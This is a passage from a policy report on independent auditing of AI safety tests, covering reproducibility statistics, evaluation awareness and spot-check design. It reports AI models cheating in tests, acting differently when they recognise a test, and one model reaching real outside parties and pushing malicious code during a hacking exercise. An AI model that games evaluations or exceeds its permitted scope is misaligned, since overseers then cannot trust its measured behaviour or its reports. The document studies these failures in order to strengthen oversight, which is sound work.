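Written agreements that last several years would reduce the pressure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of the infrastructure that evaluators depend on, recommends multi-year access terms that state how long access lasts and how evaluators can renew it. It also recommends giving each participant direct access to models and computing power. Kenya's part in an international test of AI agents fell short of these recommendations. Its access came through the exercise, and the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.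 Kenya's government was independent of the companies, but that independence didn't give it a way to continue the work on its own.

A legal right of access would be stronger than an agreement. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give their verifier prompt access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The verifier would have to describe in its report any serious limits on this access. But the developer could still replace the verifier, and the right would then pass to the new firm it chose. The right would be much more useful to an auditor with a fixed term.

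Disputes over access would still arise, since a company and its auditor can disagree in good faith about what an audit requires. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator whose decision would bind both sides. The company could object to a request and suggest an alternative, such as letting the auditor read a document on the premises without copying it. If the auditor still didn't get the information, it could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

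Brundage and colleagues go further and would have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can, when a company refuses access without a good reason. Suppose a developer says a model completed 38 of 100 dangerous tasks but won't show the auditor the results of the model's other runs. Under Kalkar and colleagues' rule, the auditor would report that it could not confirm the figure, whereas Brundage and colleagues' rule would let the auditor treat the missing runs as a sign that the model completed more tasks in them, so the developer would gain nothing by hiding a bad result.

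## Can an outsider repeat an AI safety test and get the same answer?

In Gujarat, the colleges could check auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same place, although a plant's pollution could change between the two visits. AI testers can avoid this problem because a model is a set of computer files. A developer that keeps the files unchanged can let an outsider test the same model a year later.

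Copying the method is harder, because an AI test has many more settings than a smoke sample, and a small change in one can change the score a lot. Unlike smoke, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

### Why honest testers can disagree

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured how much this matters in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 sets of four close variants and had 18 models answer each question six times.

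The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four variants in a set correctly, four times each, the average for these five fell to 86%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, which a second tester would also find, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right.

Evaluators who use different measures can seem to disagree about the facts. The same answers from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on single tries and 63% when the model had to be consistent. Consistency matters more for safeguards. If a safeguard blocks 98% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

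Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions. The test also doesn't measure dangerous abilities. The results are good evidence that repeated runs differ, but not good evidence of how much they would differ in a test of, say, virology.

A test's wording can also change its result. In one set of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three variants produced only 11 wrong answers in total. Two testers who wrote different versions of that puzzle could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same models.

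The computing power a model may use on each answer also affects the result. Kelly and colleagues found that moving from the low to the high setting raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 63% to 81% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 35% to 68%, but barely changed Gemini 4 Neon's. Because the effect differs by model, an outsider can't use a standard adjustment to correct for a different setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a similar effect in tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. Raising the usual cap on computing power changed both the agents' measured ability and how fast new models seemed to be improving. A tester with a small budget may therefore underestimate a dangerous ability.

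Scoring adds more disagreement. Kelly and colleagues used one AI model to grade the answers and another to review the failures, and the second flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly acceptable. AI judges agreed less about why models had failed. Two AI judges named the same cause in 84% of cases, and one classed 40% of the failures as near misses while the other classed 32% that way.

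Sometimes a test's answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Two labs using this key could agree and both be wrong. A recheck should therefore cover some of the questions and answers as well as the test runs.

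Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. AISI found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A tester that counts runs with cheating as successes will report a higher score than one that excludes them. Testers also have to decide how to score refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the harmless questions in Kelly and colleagues' test, and counting those refusals as correct would have raised its consistency score from 63% to 67%.

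Finally, the model may change. Before Kelly and colleagues began their final tests, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers left 3.5 Flash out. A tester who hadn't noticed the redirect would have published results for 3.6 Flash under the name 3.5 Flash.

Several of these differences can occur together, as they did when OpenAI and Epoch AI got such different FrontierMath scores for o3.

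Government institutes already do some joint testing. AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models. Joint work helps testers agree on methods, but a shared conclusion shows little about how much the two teams' results would have differed if they had worked separately.

### When is a difference too big to be chance?

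Consider again the hypothetical developer whose model scored 58 on a test of 100 tasks with a safety limit of 60. Suppose the tasks are a random sample from a much larger collection. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample, is:

√(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from about 48 to 68. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true pass rate. The limit of 60 is well inside this interval, so testers can't tell from this result whether the model is below the limit. The whole interval would fall below 60 only if the model scored 50 or less.

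Now suppose an outsider tests the same model on 100 other tasks from the same collection. Both scores contain some luck, so the standard error of the difference between them is larger:

√(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100 + *q* × (1 − *q*) ÷ 100)

where *q* is the outsider's pass rate. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the largest difference that chance would easily explain.

| Developer's score | Outsider's score | Difference | Margin for chance | Bigger than chance would easily explain? |
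|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 62 | 4 | 13.6 | No |
| 58 | 66 | 8 | 13.4 | No |
| 58 | 71 | 13 | 13.1 | No, but only just |
| 58 | 72 | 14 | 13.1 | Yes |

An outsider could therefore get 66, which is over the limit, without giving anyone a good reason to suspect the developer. A difference of 14 points would show only that something besides luck was probably involved, such as a different prompt.

The comparison is much more precise if both labs use the same 100 tasks and compare their results task by task. Suppose the scores are again 58 and 66, and the labs disagree on only ten tasks. The model succeeded only in the outsider's test on nine of them and only in the developer's test on the other one. If the labs were testing in the same way, each disagreement would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen only about 2% of the time.

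An eight-point difference between two labs' scores can be good evidence of a real discrepancy or almost none, depending on how many tasks they disagree on. If they disagree on 40 tasks, split 24 to 16, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. An outsider therefore needs the developer's result for each task as well as the total.

Using more tasks also reduces the margin of error. For a score of 58, it shrinks from about 10 points with 100 tasks to 5 with 400 and 3 with 1,000. Running the same 100 tasks repeatedly reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the error from which tasks the tester happened to choose. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are stable, which should make the extra runs cheaper.

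Occasional misbehaviour is especially easy to miss. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, a series of hacking exercises. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%. If every run had a 21% chance of misbehaviour, a tester who did only five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing none. A model that doesn't misbehave in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of nearly 4%.

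### When a model recognises the test

These calculations assume that a model behaves in the test as it would with real users. That assumption can fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's cars similarly detected emissions tests and polluted less during them, but they did so because of incriminating code that investigators could find. An AI model may come to behave differently in tests without its developer intending it. Developers often train models on artificial scenarios, and a model rewarded for behaving well in them could learn to behave well mainly when a situation looks artificial.

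AISI ran into this problem when it investigated the July incident. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. They recorded how often a model instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the volunteer who maintains a public software project.

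Mythos 5 did this in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower in newer Claude models: 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also wrote in their reasoning far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, that they might be in an alignment test (a test of whether a model stays within the limits people set for it). Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

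AISI (2026) published these findings in October, on the same day as Anthropic's analysis. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two teams agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model but disagreed about why its successors had improved. This is probably the most instructive case of two organisations examining the same behaviour, because it shows that they can agree on what the models did and still give readers different reasons to worry or relax.

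Measuring how often models recognise tests is also hard. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Apollo Research, gave figures that rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. But Forkast reports that Apollo found written signs of test awareness in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5.

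A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers who examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts where it hadn't written that it did. If models write about such suspicions less often, it could therefore mean that they recognise fewer tests or that they mention it less.

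Asking the model afterwards is also inconclusive. When AISI asked Mythos 5 what the exercise had been for, the model identified an alignment test 45% of the time, whereas it had raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that such answers don't show whether the model had recognised the test during the task. The question itself may have prompted the suspicion.

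### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A small change to a test's instructions can change the result a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with a task on which models tend to cheat. Adding one line to the instructions, which told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But the added line was the only difference, so the experiment is better evidence of cause than most.

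*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found a similar pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. This evidence is weaker because the most obviously dangerous scenarios might both look like tests and make the model more careful. In one episode, the model wrote that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated test. It then guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

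OpenAI has contrary evidence. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false. Models may do badly in some tests because they guess wrongly what the tester wants. If so, the developer's published results would make them look less safe than they are.

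However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would.

These findings can all be true because they concern different models and tasks. They make evaluation awareness harder to deal with than a defeat device, which always made cars look cleaner. An auditor can't subtract a standard amount from a model's score and has to investigate the effect for each model and kind of test. If the auditor can't do that, it may be better to give no verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

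### More realistic tests

Testers can try to make their tests harder for models to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models can distinguish a particular test from real use. An auditor could run this check first and put less weight on good behaviour in a test that models easily spot.

But hiding a test is difficult. AISI put an AI agent in a sealed-off part of its research platform to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

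Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can sometimes stop it from behaving differently when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained this habit into a model, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Outside testers almost never get this kind of access, and the method might not work on a habit that a model has picked up by accident.

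Replaying real conversations may be more practical. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI took conversations between ChatGPT and its users, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. A model awaiting release then wrote the next reply. Because the conversations were real, they contained few clues that this was a test, and the models showed test awareness about as often as in real use.

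The researchers then compared their forecasts with what happened after release. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their main forecasts before seeing the results from real use, which makes it harder to choose a flattering method afterwards.

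In one forecast, the researchers expected a form of cheating called "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it occurred in 35.2, or 21 times as often. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the replayed environment and the real one, such as tools that worked differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Two testers whose environments differ in these ways could easily get different answers.

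Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The forecasts were weaker but still informative. Outsiders could therefore use the method without a company's private data, though they would still need early access to the model. The method suits common problems better than catastrophic ones, because a sample of ordinary conversations will contain few serious attempts to build a weapon. Testers still have to create those scenarios themselves.

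### Which claims can anyone re-measure?

A system card mixes results that another tester could reproduce with opinions that no test could confirm. The table sorts some typical claims.

| Claim | Can an outsider check it? | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model completed 58 of 100 tasks | Yes, allowing for chance | The same model, tasks, settings and scoring rules |
| We tested the version we released | Yes | Fingerprints of both sets of files, and the settings |
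| We ran this test before release | Yes | Dated logs |
| No other run gave a worse result | Only if the records are complete | Logs of every run, and computing records to reveal missing ones |
| This misbehaviour will be rare in use | After release | Data from real use, measured in the same way |
| The model lacks this ability | Only in part | A successful attempt would disprove it, but failed attempts can't prove it |
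| The remaining risk is acceptable | No | The company's reasoning, so that others can argue with it |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains several claims that an outsider can't confirm by running a test. One is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which in effect means that the company has considered the important ways its models could cause harm. An auditor could name a danger that Anthropic had overlooked, but couldn't run a test to show that nothing was missing. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

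Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on values. Two people could agree that a model slightly raises the chance of a biological attack and still disagree about releasing it, because one puts more weight on the medical research it would speed up. A second auditor's opinion may be useful here, but it can't show that the first was inaccurate the way a backcheck can.

Better experiments could help resolve some disputes about interpretation. AISI and Anthropic, for example, disagreed about why the newer Claude models behaved better. If researchers suppressed a model's awareness of the test and it still left outsiders alone, that would be evidence that Anthropic's training caused the improvement.

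When a developer commits to a test and a limit in advance, some of its judgements become easier to check. Choosing the right limit is still a matter of judgement, so auditors should report their view of the limit separately from the score.

### Keeping the evidence

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the same model, prompts, tools, computing limits and scoring system, so the developer has to preserve all of them. The scoring system is easy to forget. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as their grader, with its randomness turned down to make its decisions consistent. If Google retires that model, nobody outside the company will be able to score new answers in exactly the same way.

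Shared software can remove some of the remaining differences. AISI publishes its testing framework, Inspect, for anyone to use, so a developer and an outsider can run the same code.

Complete logs let an outsider check some results without running the model again. Rescoring the saved answers avoids random variation between runs, so any difference from the reported score must come from the scoring. Logs can also reveal things a new test can't, such as whether the developer ran a test five times and reported only one result.

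It is hard to assemble a complete set of test transcripts, as Anthropic found when it searched for hacking incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of Claude breaking into outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

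Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Anthropic seems to have been trying to find everything, yet it missed a case until it had to prepare the files for an outsider. An auditor should therefore compare the logs with independent records, such as computing bills, rather than assume that a company knows where all its logs are.

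Secure hardware could provide stronger proof of what a developer ran. Some processors can isolate a program so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it while it runs. The developer would load the encrypted model and the auditor would load the test. The processor would calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of each, run the test, and sign a certificate that links the fingerprints to the score. Anyone could then verify the certificate, without the auditor ever seeing the model's files or the developer seeing the questions.

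That would remove two of the main reasons for refusing outside tests, the fear of losing the model and of leaking the questions. But a developer could still run the test several times and publish only the best certificate, unless the auditor controlled when each run started or counted the runs. Customers would also need proof that the model they use has the same fingerprint as the one tested. Brundage and colleagues place tamper-evident records at their highest level of assurance. But preserving the model and keeping full logs require no new hardware, so regulators could ask for both now.

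## How should spot checks be designed?

With a saved model and complete logs, an outside team could repeat any of a developer's tests, but it would rarely have the resources to repeat all of them. A spot check covers only a few, but it can still discourage false reporting in the rest as long as the developer can't predict which results will be checked. Duflo and colleagues relied on this uncertainty in Gujarat, where they arranged unannounced backchecks of 20% of readings.

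### What to check

People who know exactly what an auditor will examine may shift their misconduct to something else. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) found a hint of this in a randomized trial covering road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. Spot checks that recheck only the scores in the system card, the obvious target, could have the same effect.

Each village was about to surface a dirt road with money, typically about $8,800, from a national programme. Officials could steal some of it by claiming to have bought more rock or paid more workers than they had. Before construction began, villages chosen by lottery were told that government auditors were certain to examine their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%.

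Olken measured the theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road, estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and compared the likely cost with what the village had reported. They also built four short roads of their own to learn how much material is lost in honest construction. About 28% of reported spending was missing in villages that were not guaranteed an audit. Guaranteeing an audit cut this by roughly eight percentage points, although the estimate ranged from five to nine depending on the method, and the lowest estimate could be due to chance.

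Officials in the audited villages gave more of the jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. Olken calls this evidence only suggestive, since the relatives might have been better workers. Still, an AI developer that expected checks only on its biology scores might be less honest about its hacking tests. Every test should therefore have some chance of being selected, and the outside team should check the questions, settings and scoring as well as the final result.

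### How often to check

The Indonesian audits seem to have worked mainly as a threat. Missing spending fell about as much in villages the auditors visited only after engineers had measured the road as in villages they also visited during construction, so the auditors' corrections can't explain the fall. AI developers should therefore be told before they start testing that someone will recheck part of their work. A surprise check might expose a false result, but it couldn't have deterred the developer from reporting it.

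How many results to recheck depends on how many false ones the developer is likely to have reported. Suppose it reports *N* results, *k* of them are false, and a lottery selects *n* for rechecking. The lottery misses every false result only if all *n* come from the *N* − *k* accurate ones. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the chance of catching at least one false result is:

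1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

The table gives this chance for a developer that reports 50 results.

| Results rechecked | 1 false result | 2 false results | 5 false results | 10 false results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 19% | 42% | 69% |
| 10 | 20% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 25 | 50% | 76% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Random spot checks are better at catching habitual cheating than a single lie, yet a developer has most to gain from misreporting the one result that would delay a release. If outsiders rechecked a random 20% of results in each release, they would have a 20% chance of catching a single false result. If the developer falsified one result in each of four releases, they would have a 59% chance of catching at least one.

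Ten clean rechecks are also weaker evidence than they might seem. If 11 of the 50 results were false, there would still be about a 6% chance that the lottery picked none of them.

These figures assume that rechecking a false result always exposes it. If it does so only 70% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of five false results with ten rechecks drops from 69% to 54%. The Indonesian auditors had this problem. They reported something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but mostly faulty paperwork, such as missing receipts, and rarely proof of theft. Almost 20% of the spending was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited.

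A thorough check may therefore be worth several quick ones. *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance* (Baris, Gupta and Araral, 2025) finds that when regulators are short of staff and firms can game their checks, better inspections deter more than extra inspections or larger fines.

### At random or on suspicion?

Gujarat's pollution regulator mostly inspected the plants it suspected. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In an experiment alongside the audit trial, researchers doubled inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random.

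The extra visits did little to reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported that inspections rose from about two a year to four and that officials cited these plants for more violations, but that the fall in pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. At the time, the researchers attributed this to the many steps between an inspection and a penalty.

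Their later analysis, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), puts more weight on which plants the inspectors visited. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. The researchers estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from simulations using a model fitted to the experiment, so its exact size depends on the model's assumptions. The explanation is still plausible, particularly because the regulator found more of the extreme polluters despite having what the researchers describe as poor information about the plants.

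An outside team checking an AI developer should be free to choose some of the results it checks. It might pick a score just under a safety limit, a test on which a new model did worse than its weaker predecessor, or a test that staff ran six times, according to the logs.

Some spot checks should be random rather than targeted at suspicious results. Gujarat's inspectors had years of experience with the same kinds of plant, whereas nobody has much experience of what a falsified AI safety result looks like. A developer could also learn what attracts suspicion. If the team checked only scores within five points of a limit, a developer could avoid a check by reporting a false score 20 points below it. A random check could still catch that score. Random checks also allow a fair estimate of how common false results are, which targeted checks would exaggerate.

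### How much to announce

To save money, many air-quality sites in the United States used to measure fine particles only one day in six, on a schedule the EPA published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite observations from 2001 to 2013 and found that the air was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days than on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekends and weekdays.

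Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, and the gap disappeared when a site closed, so people were probably responding to the schedule. They were also more selective than the average gap suggests. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero after a spell of clean air. AI developers may be similarly tempted only when a model is near a threshold, so a good record on easy tests is weak evidence of how they will behave when a result is close.

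Developers should therefore know how many checks to expect but never which tests or dates they will cover. The EPA has partly moved in this direction. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) recommended that the agency stop publishing the calendar widely and share it only with the state, local and tribal bodies that run the monitors, and their laboratories. The EPA agreed. But some of these recipients still have a reason to use the calendar, because local governments can also lose money when an area breaks the pollution limit. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running.

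The inspector general's own analysis, which covers 2014 to 2020, supports Zou's general point better than the specific result. Around sites that monitored one day in three, pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days. The results were inconclusive for sites that monitored one day in six, which were Zou's main subject.

Pollution was also about 4% higher when sites that were supposed to run every day were offline. A missing day at these sites could mean that the equipment broke or that someone switched it off. The inspector general found no proof of bad intent at any particular site. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a way to test whether local governments skip measurements when they expect the air to get worse. An AI developer's logs will have gaps too, and most will be innocent. But a missing log should still make a test more likely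 to be rechecked, because otherwise a developer could avoid a check by losing the log.

A company can also adjust its behaviour if it can watch a check as it happens. Texas gave one company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and according to a news report cited by the inspector general, the company allegedly used them to time its emissions. Oklahoma gave the same company similar data but stopped after receiving a similar allegation. An AI developer that runs the model on its own servers can usually see an outside team's questions as they arrive. The team should run a frozen copy of the model on machines where the developer can't read the questions until the check is over.

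### Who should check, and when to pick the sample

An AI developer's regular auditor is a poor choice for rechecking results it has already approved. A separate team, like the one used in Gujarat, would be better, but its members would come from the same small pool of experts as the auditor's staff, so details of upcoming checks could easily leak.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects a selection of American company audits each year, had its inspection plans leaked to KPMG, one of the firms it inspects. In 2013, the board found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected. KPMG hired one of the board's inspectors in 2015, and he brought confidential documents with him, including that year's list of planned inspections. In March 2016, another board employee leaked the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the board was about to inspect, according to *In the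 Matter of David Britt, CPA* (2021), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

KPMG had already issued its reports on these clients, but auditors had 45 days to put together their final files. Staff used the remaining time to review and revise the files for seven banks. That year, the inspectors did not criticize how KPMG had audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had been a regular weakness. They even praised the quality of two of the revised audits.

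After KPMG reported the leak, the board inspected ten other banks instead and found deficiencies in this part of the audit at six of them. The comparison isn't exact because the banks were different, but the leak had evidently made the original inspections almost worthless.

Records should be locked before anyone picks the sample, because the selection could leak. Once a developer has filed its results and logs, it can't use a leaked list of selected records to change them. KPMG now locks its audit files within two business days of issuing a report.

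A law that creates spot checks for AI should make leaking the selection an offence in its own right, because general fraud law may not cover it. KPMG admitted the facts in its case and paid $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). But courts later threw out the fraud convictions of several people involved, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the government had conceded its evidence didn't show the inspection plans were "property", which its case required.

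### Who should see the result

In Indonesia, auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so embarrassment and lost votes were probably the main penalties. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in those villages, but this estimate covers fewer villages and is therefore less certain than the main finding.

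The trial also tested monitoring by villagers. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to meetings where officials had to account for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending hardly changed on average. The comment forms helped where schools handed them out, because village leaders then couldn't steer the forms towards their supporters.

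An outside AI team should likewise send its findings to the regulator and the public without going through the developer first. For each test it repeated, it could publish the developer's score, its own score, and whether the gap was small enough to accept, while keeping dangerous questions secret. The developer's employees also need a way to tell the team about a suspicious test without going through their managers.

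### How large a gap should cause concern?

Two honest testers will rarely get exactly the same score, so the outside team needs a tolerance band, which is the largest gap it will accept without investigating.

Suppose a model can complete half of a large collection of dangerous tasks, and the developer and the outside team each test it on a different random sample of 100. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 7.1 percentage points.

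A discrepancy is worrying when the outside team's score is higher, because the developer may have understated the danger. The table shows roughly how often different bands would raise an alarm in that case. The last column assumes that a dishonest developer subtracted 20 points from its true result.

| Largest gap accepted | False alarm on one honest result | At least one false alarm in ten honest results | Alarm on a result lowered by 20 points |
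|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 24% | 94% | 98% |
| 10 points | 8% | 56% | 92% |
| 15 points | 2% | 16% | 76% |
| 20 points | 0.2% | 2% | 50% |

A five-point band would put almost every honest developer under suspicion, while a 20-point band would miss half of these large falsifications. The best solution is to use more questions. With 400 on each side, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, and a ten-point band would wrongly flag only 0.2% of honest results and catch nearly all the lowered ones.

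If that costs too much, a gap of more than ten points could lead to a closer look instead of an accusation. The team would rerun the developer's original questions, compare the answers one by one and read the logs, which should resolve most false alarms.

A developer that knew the band might lower its scores by nine points to stay inside it. A recheck would still raise an alarm about 44% of the time, because chance can widen the gap between the reported and rechecked scores as well as narrow it.

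Small reductions across many tests are harder to spot one at a time, but the team can average the gaps. If a developer lowered ten rechecked scores by five points each, the average gap would be about five points. An honest developer would produce an average that large only about 1% of the time. The team should still check each gap separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, as they could in Gujarat's accuracy formula.

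### A design for an AI developer

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans 50 safety tests for a new model. A regulator, or the body that assigns auditors, keeps the register and runs the lottery.

| Day | What happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer registers all 50 tests, with their settings, scoring rules and safety limits | Dropping a test or moving a limit after seeing the score |
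| 20 | It freezes the model and files every result and log | Tidying the records after learning what outsiders will check |
| 21 | A public lottery picks ten tests, and the outside team picks three more | Predicting or influencing the selection |
| 22–35 | The outside team reruns the 13 tests on the frozen model | Testing a different version |
| 36 | The team publishes its findings | Burying a bad result |

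The developer can run extra tests after day 0 if it reports them as late additions, but it can't change the limits. A crude example from KPMG shows why. The SEC found that some staff lowered the pass mark on their own training exams by editing a number in a web link, and sometimes passed with fewer than 25% of the answers right.

For each selected test, the outside team reruns the developer's 100 questions and adds 100 of its own that the developer has never seen. Beforehand, it tries both sets on a few older models to make sure the sets are equally difficult.

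Suppose the developer reported that its model completed 38 of 100 dangerous tasks. If the outside team gets a score of 40 on the old tasks and 36 on the new ones, it has no reason to doubt the report. If it gets 60 on both, the developer may have used weaker settings, tested another version or invented the figure, and the logs should help the team tell which. If it gets 40 on the old tasks and 62 on the new ones, the model may have learned to fail or refuse the familiar tasks, perhaps because they leaked into its training data.

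Repeating a test exactly can't reveal weak elicitation, so the team should try harder to elicit the model's capabilities on its three chosen tests, using better tools, more attempts and further training. It should report these results separately, because a higher score would show that the original test was weak but not that the developer had misreported its result.

### Cost and release dates

Suppose preparing secure machines, vetting the staff and writing new questions costs $400,000, and rerunning each test costs another $40,000. Checking 13 tests would then cost $920,000. Drawing ten more tests by lottery would raise the total to $1.32 million, a 43% increase, and double the chance of catching a single false result from 20% to 40%.

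These prices are invented, but real checks often have high fixed costs. Zou cites EPA figures from 1993 in which measuring particles at a site every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day. Six times as many measurements cost only about twice as much. The saving per test would be smaller for AI tests that each need a lot of computing power.

Developers are more likely to object to the delay. In the example, the team publishes 16 days after the model is finished. The developer could use some of that time for other release work, and the team could leave less important tests until after the release. The team should first run the tests that determine whether the model needs stronger safeguards. If it can't finish one of them in time, it should say so publicly, and the developer should either wait or explain why it won't.

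Companies often keep adjusting a model until the last minute. A developer whose one false result was drawn in the lottery could therefore make a small change, call the model a new version and ask for a new draw. If one redraw is allowed, the chance that the false result gets rechecked falls from 20% to 4%. To prevent this, any test selected for the old version should stay selected for the new one, with extra tests drawn if the change is substantial.

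### Models used only inside the company

A check triggered by a release will never cover a model that the company only uses internally. Such a model could still help staff write code, run experiments or train its successor, and it could do damage if it escaped their control or someone stole it. Developers could also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Those months would be a predictable gap in outside checks, like the days between scheduled air measurements.

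For models in use inside the company, the trigger could be a date instead of a release. If there were a 10% chance of a check each week, a model used for six months would have only about a 6% chance of avoiding one. The developer would have to keep its test results and logs up to date, since it would have no time to prepare them once a check was called.

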